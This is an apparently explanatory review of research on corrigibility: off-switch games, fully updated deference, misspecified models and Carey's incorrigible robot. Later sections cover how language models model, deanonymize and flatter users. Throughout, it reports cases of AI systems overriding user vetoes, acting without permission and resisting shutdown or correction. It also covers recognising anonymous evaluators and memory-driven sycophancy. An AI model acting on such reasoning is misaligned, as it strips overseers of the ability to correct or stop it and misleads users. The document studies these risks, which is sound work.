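| Best expected result without waiting | 0 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Δ with a faultless user | 5 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Δ with a user who errs 5% of the time | 4.25 | 5.35 | −0.305 |
| Δ with a user who always says yes | −5 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, the assistant is about as uncertain as it can be about what the user wants. An answer from a user who makes no mistakes would be worth 5, but waiting for the automatic yes loses 5. Uncertainty therefore gives a learner a reason to wait only if the teacher's answer depends on the value of the action.

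Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this precise. If the human's choice has nothing to do with U, like a lightning strike that happens to switch the robot off, then waiting is a random mixture of acting and switching off, and a mixture cannot beat the better of the two. Their Theorem 2, for normally distributed beliefs, separates the effects:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) is the slope of the human's policy, or how much more likely approval becomes as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If approval is equally likely for good and bad actions, the slope and the first term are both zero, however large σ is.

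A low Δ can mean that the assistant already knows what the user wants, or that the user's click will not reveal it. If an assistant confused the two and set p at 0.95 because the user approves 95% of requests, it would expect to gain 8.5 by deleting the folders, even if the true p were 0.5.

### Advice and vetoes

Neth argues that a learner uncertain about human preferences may still refuse to defer, partly because it may not be certain to learn what the human actually prefers. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, and so is 90% sure that she will want it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference. But her answer could mislead Rob if the line is noisy, or if she is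 lying or deceiving herself. If that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

According to Neth, this is consistent with Good's theorem, even though the learner gives up nothing to hear Alice's answer. The theorem concerns advice, which leaves the learner free to choose, while deferring gives the teacher a veto.

In the folder example at p = 0.99, deletion is still worth 5.17 on average after a no from the user who errs 5% of the time. The assistant would delete the folders after either answer, so the answer is worth zero as advice. If a no is a veto, the assistant loses that 5.17 whenever the user says no. This happens with probability 0.059, so the average loss is the 0.305 calculated earlier. The threshold of 0.974 is the value of p that a no lowers to exactly two thirds, where deleting and not deleting are equally good.

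An assistant that listens to every answer and then overrides the no would satisfy Good's theorem perfectly. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

Neth accepts that a learner with reasonable starting beliefs and good reasons for its confidence is right not to defer to a teacher who makes mistakes. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If teachers make mistakes, designers instead have to give the learner the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

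The assistant is 99% sure that the tax folder should be deleted, but the better-informed colleague is only 50% sure. With a user who errs 5% of the time, the assistant calculates that waiting is worth 0.305 less than deleting, so it deletes the folder. By the colleague's probabilities, deleting loses 5 on average, while waiting would have gained 4.25.

Neth's other reason is that a learner may not value learning at all. Good's theorem assumes that the learner maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A learner whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. A learner may also turn down free information if its probabilities are ranges instead of exact numbers, or if it doubts its own updating. It may have reason to doubt its updating because exact Bayesian updating is computationally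 intractable in general.

These cases show that the theorem does not cover every possible learner, but not how often real systems would refuse to learn. Neth grants that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules. The objection from misleading answers is more serious in practice, because it needs only a confident learner and a teacher who gives one or two wrong answers in a hundred.

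An AI may also defer for reasons other than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, the AI chooses between acting and asking based on the rewards it has learned to expect from each. It could therefore keep asking even when it no longer had doubts about the human's preferences, as long as it expected more reward from asking than from acting.

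### When the learner knows something the teacher does not

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

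| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. The best the user can do is refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The best policy therefore has the assistant act without permission half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

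Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. If that side is the human, the AI can always defer, as in the original game. If it is the AI, the AI never needs to wait, because it already knows whatever the human's answer could tell it. Full communication has a similar effect. If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could decide correctly every time, and the average would rise to 2.

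Partial improvements in what the user can see or what the AI can communicate can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best policy has the assistant always wait if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, but run one of the two types of code without asking if the user can see the whole number. In games that Garber and colleagues construct, letting the AI send one more kind of message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

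The shared payoff does not fall in any of these cases, and in the variant it rises from 1 to 4/3. Less deference is therefore an improvement as measured by this payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. They also leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a learner foresees that its teacher will wrongly approve its plan. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, which would mean a loss of 840 for the operator. The operator cannot see the bracket. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30% and expects to gain 430 if there is none, so the plan looks worth 49 on average and she would approve it. Asking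 carries a penalty of 100. The robot foresees her approval and carries out the plan without asking.

The result would be different if the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question would then be a warning, and she would stop the plan. Tong calculates that this arrangement would be worth 96 more on average than never asking, even though the robot is only 50% sure that the operator would mind the damage. The robot in this model can only act or ask. If it could also describe the bracket or decline the job, it would have other ways to avoid the accident.

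Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn about the danger from the accidents. The robot can also teach her what a question means by asking only when there is a hazard. In Tong's model this takes one more accident, because she approves the first plan it asks about before she has taken in the warning. Tong suggests designing interfaces so that questions are rare and therefore informative. An assistant that asked about every deletion would not warn its user in this way, because it would ask whether or not anything was wrong.

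## When the learner believes it has nothing left to learn

An assistant that keeps learning about a truthful user eventually stops asking questions, because the answers are no longer worth the trouble of asking. This does no harm if what it has learned is right, but if it has learned something wrong, people will want to correct the assistant, and by then it may see no reason to let them.

The off-switch game leaves out part of this problem because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. A robot with other sources might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act.

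The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this possibility into a general objection to attempts to make a system corrigible (willing to let its makers correct it or shut it down) by keeping it uncertain about its goal. The objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, is that a learner has no further reason to defer to people once it has taken in all the evidence it expects to get.

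### The argument

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a machine that makes office supplies. The machine is designed to give people what they want, and it assigns equal probability to their wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine then rules out blue paperclips and assigns a probability of one half to each of the other two options.

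Suppose the machine has two equally likely theories about which product people want. Making the right one is worth 100, and making the wrong one is worth nothing. A guess is then worth 50 on average, and so is a half-and-half mix. If the machine lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want without it. If they would achieve 60, shutdown is better than guessing. More theories strengthen the case for shutdown, because a guess among 1,000 equally likely ones is worth only 0.1 on average.

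But the machine can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right, and then make that product. Refusing is worth 100 if it can find out for certain, and 70 if it would be right only 70% of the time, which is still more than 60.

The general argument has five steps:

1. The learner's goal depends on evidence about people. Its designers did not write down what people want. They wrote a rule for working it out from what people say and do.
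2. The learner can gather this evidence by watching people and asking them questions, without letting them stop it.
3. Once it has the evidence, it gains nothing by deferring.
4. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now.
5. The designers probably got the rule wrong, so the learner will end up with a goal that people do not share.

In the example, all the machine's theories about what people want involve office supplies. If people want something else entirely, the machine can learn everything its rule allows and still end up making paperclips in their favourite colour. Its makers would then want to change the rule, but the machine would evaluate the change by its current rule, under which a machine that stopped making paperclips would be a failure.

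### Objections and replies

Designers might try to block the second step by making the learner believe that it cannot discover what people want by observing them, but the learner would then learn nothing from a person's decision to press the switch. It would treat a shutdown like the lightning strike in the off-switch game, which gives a robot no reason to wait.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, who disputes the third step. Russell expects a learner with weak starting beliefs to act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it can still learn more. Yudkowsky replies that the learner will stop exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. If the learner could never find out whether people want red paperclips or staples, it would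 act on the average of the two theories, as though its goal were fixed.

Russell also argues that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the learner should ask permission for it unless it is sure people would agree. In the example, however, all three theories imply that people should agree, because staying on leads to 100 and shutdown to 60. If the programmer still reaches for the switch after the learner has offered to find out first, the learner can explain this only as a mistake, and a confident learner has no reason to wait for a human whose refusals it regards as mistakes.

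The fourth step assumes that people would have to manage without the machine after a shutdown. They might repair and restart it, which could make shutdown worth nearly 100 as well. But this removes the machine's incentive to resist shutdown only if the repaired version would pursue the same goal. If people wanted to change the rule, the machine would still have that incentive.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fifth step. Russell objects that the machine could become certain of such a bad goal only if its starting beliefs ruled out everything except office supplies. He adds that if the learner's final goal differed only slightly from the true one, people might get 99.9% of what was possible, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky replies that no rule anyone can currently state would come that close. The disagreement depends on whether a learner can end up with a wrong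 model of people that no further evidence would correct.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning what people want is simpler to write than a full list of their wishes. Russell compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a huge number. But Yudkowsky says this simplicity would not make a learner with the wrong rule accept shutdown.

Uncertainty can keep a learner cautious while it still lacks much of the evidence. That may be long enough if researchers improve their rules as fast as learners improve. But uncertainty cannot replace a rule that gives the right answer once the learner has the evidence. Designers wanted a correctable learner partly because they doubted they could write such a rule.

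### Why behaviour does not determine values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that observing people is not enough to show which rule is right. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives how much each outcome is worth to the person, and a planner, which turns the reward function into choices and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the choices, and for any choices and any reward function, some planner would produce those choices from that reward function.

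The folder example shows this with two options. Suppose that whenever the assistant asks about the tax folder, the user clicks "keep". At least three accounts of the user fit:

| Account of the user | Worth of keeping | Worth of deleting | How the user chooses | Predicted answer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensible** | +1 | −1 | Picks the better option | Keep | Keep |
| **Perverse** | −1 | +1 | Picks the worse option | Keep | Delete |
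| **Indifferent** | 0 | 0 | Clicks "keep" out of habit | Keep | Either |

Noisy answers do not help the assistant tell the sensible user from the perverse one. Suppose the user clicks "keep" 95% of the time. This could be a sensible user who wants the folder and errs 5% of the time, or a perverse user who wants it gone and errs 95% of the time. Any sequence of clicks is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule, collecting more answers never changes the odds between them.

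Armstrong and Mindermann assume a learner that already knows how the person would behave in every situation. It can predict every answer, so watching teaches it nothing more, but it may still have the person's values exactly backwards. This is an extreme case of predicting an answer without knowing its value. An assistant that got the values backwards in this way would delete the folder and turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 1.

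Telling the learner to prefer simpler explanations would not rule out the perverse account, even though that account looks far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program can reverse both the reward function and the planner with a few extra instructions, so the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one. An account in which the person wants nothing and just behaves that way is among the simplest.

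Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is much longer because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A language model may acquire similar assumptions from human writing, which is full of explanations of why people did foolish things. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient, and the theorem does not show otherwise. But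 if an assumption is wrong and still fits every choice people make, the learner cannot discover the error by observing more choices.

### When the model leaves something out

A learner can also predict its teacher's answer wrongly because its model is misspecified, meaning that the true description of the teacher is not among the hypotheses it considers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such a model affects whether a robot follows orders.

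In their setting, a human orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Every action has numerical features φ, such as how much disk space a deletion would free and how old the files are. Its value is a weighted sum of these features,

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + … + θ_d φ_d(a).

The human knows the weights θ, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. The human usually orders good actions but sometimes errs, and the probability of ordering action a is proportional to exp(R(a)/β). With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

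Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more value it produces than a robot that always obeys. They prove that if the model is correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. As such a robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best. A more error-prone human lets the robot gain a larger advantage eventually, but also makes the weights harder to learn.

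They then ran simulations with 10 actions and 10 features in which the robot's model had too many features or too few. With extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. With missing features, it was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes produced less value than a robot that obeyed every order.

Suppose our assistant knows each folder's size and age but has no feature for whether a tax inspector might ask for the folder. When the user orders the assistant to keep a large, old folder of tax returns, the order looks like a mistake, and the assistant may override it. An unnecessary feature, such as the colour of the folder's icon, gives the assistant another way to explain an order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include extra features rather than risk leaving one out.

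One proposed test for missing features is to check whether the orders a robot receives fit any set of feature weights. A robot that acts on estimated weights will follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action best. With ten features, each of ten randomly generated actions is best under some weights. With one feature, only two of the ten can be best, the action with the most of it and the action with the least. So if many orders are for actions that aren't best under any weights, the robot is probably missing features.

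The test uses a trial period of ten orders, all of which the robot obeys. For each order, the robot finds the weights that would make that order most probable, ignoring the other nine, and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action using those weights. If the robot has the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the match is too rare, the robot concludes that its model is incomplete and obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the full set did just as well.

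Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

### Errors that a trial period misses

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass the trial and still ignore its teacher. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) A human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot treat the two as one, so it appears to predict the human's choice correctly every time. When the trial ends, the robot acts on its own and always takes the worse action. If the better action were to shut down, the robot would never do it.

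Carey also constructs a game in which the error is in the robot's goal. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human could reveal about θ would change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and it loses 50. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

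A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot treats the instruction as evidence about θ, and such evidence makes no difference to it. The result improves if the programmers make the robot obey shutdown instructions whatever it believes. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average.

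A robot built this way might still avoid situations where people can reach the button. Carey considers rewarding it for shutting down, but with a large reward it would shut down even when nothing was wrong. If the reward only made up for what the robot lost by shutting down, it worked when avoiding the button carried a small penalty but failed when avoiding it brought a small gain.

The earlier theorems do not cover these cases because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions from what it observes. Carey thinks a shutdown mechanism should not depend on that assumption, since people need the mechanism most when something else has failed. Carey recommends a small, separate program that could override the rest of the system and that engineers could check rigorously. The robot would also need a reason not to disable this program. Carey considers such a design feasible but does not provide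 one.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Milli et al. and Carey as opposite sides of a debate over whether learning goals under uncertainty is a benefit or a flaw. Their results are compatible. A robot with a good model improves on its orders by disobeying some of them, but a robot with a bad model may disobey because it believes it is doing the same.

### Leaving room for an unknown hypothesis

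A learner might notice that its model is wrong if people do something to which the model assigned almost no probability. One commenter on the online essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* uses this point to answer the problem of fully updated deference. The commenter argues that a learner that reasons well should suspect it is missing a hypothesis if frightened people try to shut it down when it was sure they would not. About 30 bits of surprise, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion event, should be enough to prompt this suspicion, the commenter suggests.

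This answer works only if the learner reserves some probability for hypotheses it cannot yet state, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses a learner already has. Suppose each of its stated hypotheses gives the shutdown attempt a probability of one in a billion. The learner also reserves one in a million for "something I have not thought of", under which the attempt has an even chance. Once the attempt happens, the probability of the reserve rises from one in a million to about 99.8%. With no reserve, the learner would have to settle for whichever existing hypothesis explained the attempt least badly, perhaps that the people were confused.

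The even chance in this calculation is arbitrary, because a hypothesis that nobody has stated makes no predictions. Such a hypothesis also does not indicate which action is best, so designers would have to specify separately that the learner should stop when the reserve becomes large. Stating every hypothesis in advance is impractical. *Against strong bayesianism* points out that an ideal reasoner would need hypotheses covering every way the universe could be, and no high-level language can yet describe them all.

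Ordinary refusals are also much less surprising than a one-in-a-billion event. If the assistant is certain the user wants a folder gone, but knows the user errs 5% of the time, a refusal carries only 4.3 bits of surprise. Seven independent refusals would add up to about 30 bits, the same as the one-in-a-billion event. But if the assistant thinks a confused user tends to stay confused, the later refusals add little. An assistant that has both the user's values and the user's errors backwards would predict every refusal correctly, so it would never be surprised.

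*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that designers most need to guarantee that a system still understands that it may be flawed as it learns more. Designers can easily give a toy system starting beliefs that never let it lose this doubt. This would be much harder with a realistic general-purpose reasoner, which has to become confident about many things while keeping this one doubt.

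In the discussion, the essay's author adds that a system must stay correctable even when its designers got its goals wrong. The commenter objects that no rational agent should accept corrections indefinitely from people who keep changing their minds, and that a good reasoner would ignore only unreasonable corrections. But a learner with a mistaken goal may be unable to tell a reasonable correction from an unreasonable one, because its model has no hypothesis under which the correction makes sense.

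## How AI systems form a picture of the person who will judge them

The learners in the off-switch game and its variants start with hypotheses about people that a designer wrote down. A language model has to form its own from the text of the current conversation, any record of earlier ones, and whatever its training data contained about this person or similar people. The resulting internal picture of the person is called a user model. The better it is, the more of the person's answers the system can predict.

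### Finding a user model inside the system

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. If the model tracks the user's age, these numbers should contain that information. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose activations anyone can inspect. They had language models role-play users of a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status to produce 13,900 labelled conversations. After each conversation, they added a line such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the 5,120 activations at the end of that line.

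Chen and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability with the same S-shaped curve that the Bradley-Terry formula applies to score gaps. On conversations they had held back from training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

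A probe can find information that the system never uses. To test whether the model used this information, Chen and colleagues pushed its activations in a direction such as "older adult" while it wrote its reply, and left the conversation unchanged. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated replies under two opposite settings. When they used the more effective of two sets of probes, GPT-4 could tell which reply went with which setting in 93–100% of cases. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

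*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) weakens the first half of this evidence. Its classifier, trained on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, reached 91–98% accuracy from the user's messages alone, without access to a language model's activations. The role-played users' wording revealed who they were supposed to be, so the probes' accuracy cannot show that the model had formed a picture of them. The flight example is harder to explain this way, because the wording was the same before and after the change. But it shows only that the activations can affect the reply, not that the model had inferred the user's status on its own.

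Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used natural conversations instead, along with adversarial prompts. They wanted to recover the model's picture of the user, even if that picture is wrong. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 attributes, and recorded the probabilities it gave. They then compressed its activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and fed these into a second copy of the model. This copy received the questions but not the conversation, so it could match the first copy's answers only by using the 128 numbers. They trained both the compression and the step that feeds in the numbers until the answers matched.

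Editing those numbers changed the model's answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, a shift from one value of an attribute to another flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 21% for an equally large shift in the raw activations and 13% for a random shift. The edits also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes. Changing the user's apparent intent also changed whether the model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

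Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on conversations that open with an explicit cue about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on conversations of the same kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural ones. Probes trained on natural conversations scored between 0.66 and 0.72. A dashboard built from such staged conversations could therefore be wrong about how a chatbot represents its real users.

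### What a text gives away about its writer

Outside researchers can test what closed models infer about users, even though they cannot inspect the models' activations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 students at US colleges who used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then guessed each student's political views from these conversations. The students found GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both models did better on personality, which everyday queries probably reveal more often than politics.

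Frontier models can often name the writer as well. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. In a test on recent Reddit comments, it found the right username for 31%.

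The model's success at identifying a writer depended on how familiar it already was with them. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It named the writers of 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the writers of 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the past year, but only 2% of comments by inactive users. Its stated confidence was also informative, as it was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more.

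In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes the same ability from the perspective of a writer the model identified. Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of 125 unpublished words with its memory feature off, and did so again on a friend's computer. Semafor repeated the result with a passage from a reporter's book in *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), but the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

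AI systems can find out more about a person by searching the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave search agents summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. All of these users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

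Rewording a text only partly hides who wrote it. When Desai and colleagues had another model disguise the style of a set of private reviews, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the authors fell from about 41% to about 15%. For research papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, perhaps because the content also identifies the authors.

An AI system probably can't name a contractor who rates its outputs and has published little. But it may recognise a well-known researcher who evaluates it anonymously, and it can then draw on everything it has learned about that person's opinions. Desai and colleagues found a hint of this when they gave Opus 5.5 a username and asked for comments in that person's style. The model later attributed at least one of its imitations to the right person for 45% of the accounts it knew well and had identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts it neither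 knew nor could identify. But the model was judging its own imitations, and imitating someone's style is easier than predicting their answer to a new question.

### How well systems predict people's answers

An accuracy figure for such predictions needs to be compared with how accurate a system would be if it predicted the most common answer for everyone, and with how often people give the same answer when asked twice, since nobody is perfectly consistent.

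*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and work, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the questionnaire, test and games. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one participant at a time, excluding the answers it had to predict, and predicted how that person had answered.

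| | Same answer for everyone | Prediction from demographics | Prediction from interview and survey | Participants' own repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social survey (accuracy)** | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| **Personality (average error, five-point scale)** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| **Economic games (average error, scale of 0 to 1)** | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Predictions based on a participant's age, race, income and similar facts were hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and the participants' own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 percentage points). An open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. On the economic games, however, none of the personal information helped, so what people say about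 themselves may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

A person's consistency is a useful yardstick for how well a system can predict their answers, but it is not a strict limit. A system that always predicts the person's usual answer can be right more often than the person repeats an answer. Agreement between raters is not a strict limit for the same reason.

Results from a second group of participants are less encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Researchers use it to build "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the original twins predicted held-back answers with 71.7% accuracy. The participants were 81.7% consistent with their own answers, so the twins reached about 88% of that level.

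That ratio makes the twins look better than they are. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a certain article. Accuracy was one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Full twins scored 0.748, twins given only demographic facts 0.746, and a model given no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20.

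Park and colleagues checked whether their simulations had the same weakness. Those that used only demographics did. They agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations that used the interview and survey agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. The newer model and the questions may each explain part of the difference from the twins. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and clues to another four in ten, whereas the new studies by Peng and colleagues often covered unfamiliar topics. Likewise, a system that has seen many of a user's past approvals should predict the next routine approval more accurately than the user's reaction to something new.

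Predicting a group is a different task from predicting its members. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. On opinion surveys, about 6% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution. But averages can still be hard to predict. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from surveying only ten people.

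An assistant that can perfectly forecast what a group wants can still learn a lot by asking an individual user. Suppose it knows that exactly 70% of users want their old folders deleted, but knows nothing else about the current user. Then p for this user is 0.7. A truthful answer would carry 0.88 bits, and with the payoffs used earlier, waiting for it would be worth 6 points.

For people who rate AI outputs, the comparisons are mostly with other raters, as with InstructGPT's reward models. The language model that Jain and colleagues used as a judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of the replies they checked. A majority is usually easier to predict than one rater, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Neither comparison measures how often the same rater would give the same verdict again.

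### When the system remembers the user

Many chatbots now keep a memory of each user, which gives them more to predict from. Jain and colleagues used their two weeks of conversations to test whether such memory leads to more sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

Jain and colleagues took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided in all ten cases that the poster was in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions that any student might ask and gave them to five models. Each model answered under three conditions: without any context, with a participant's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a language model had distilled from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something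 wrong.

| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| **GPT 5.1** | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| **GPT 4.1 Mini** | 73% | +4 | +16 |

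Other results are evidence against the idea that these models flattered the participants because they knew them better. How accurately a model had guessed a participant's personality made no significant difference. Conversations that had nothing to do with the participant also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the memory profile, had more influence than the facts in the profile.

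When the models explained political topics, participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference to these ratings, but the match was closer when the model had guessed the participant's politics more accurately. Compared with no guess, a guess rated "very accurate" went with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The same participants rated both the guesses and the explanations, so generous raters could account for part of this link.

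The study covered only 38 students and used models from 2025, so it cannot settle how current systems behave, and the GPT 5.1 result shows that memory does not always increase sycophancy. The study does distinguish becoming more agreeable, which a system can do without knowing anything about the user, from matching the user's opinions, which requires an at least roughly accurate model of the user.

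### Allowing for what the teacher did not see

A learner can also get more information from feedback if it has a picture of the teacher. Raters approved of the simulated robot hand described earlier when it hovered between the object and the viewer, because they believed it was holding the object. A learner that took the approval at face value would conclude that hovering is good, but one that knew what the raters believed could correctly conclude that holding the object is good.

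Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this idea mathematically. They assume that a person cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour and gives each a weight. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The person's score is the same sum over the features the person believes are present. The learner knows both the real features and the believed ones, and has to work out the weights from the scores.

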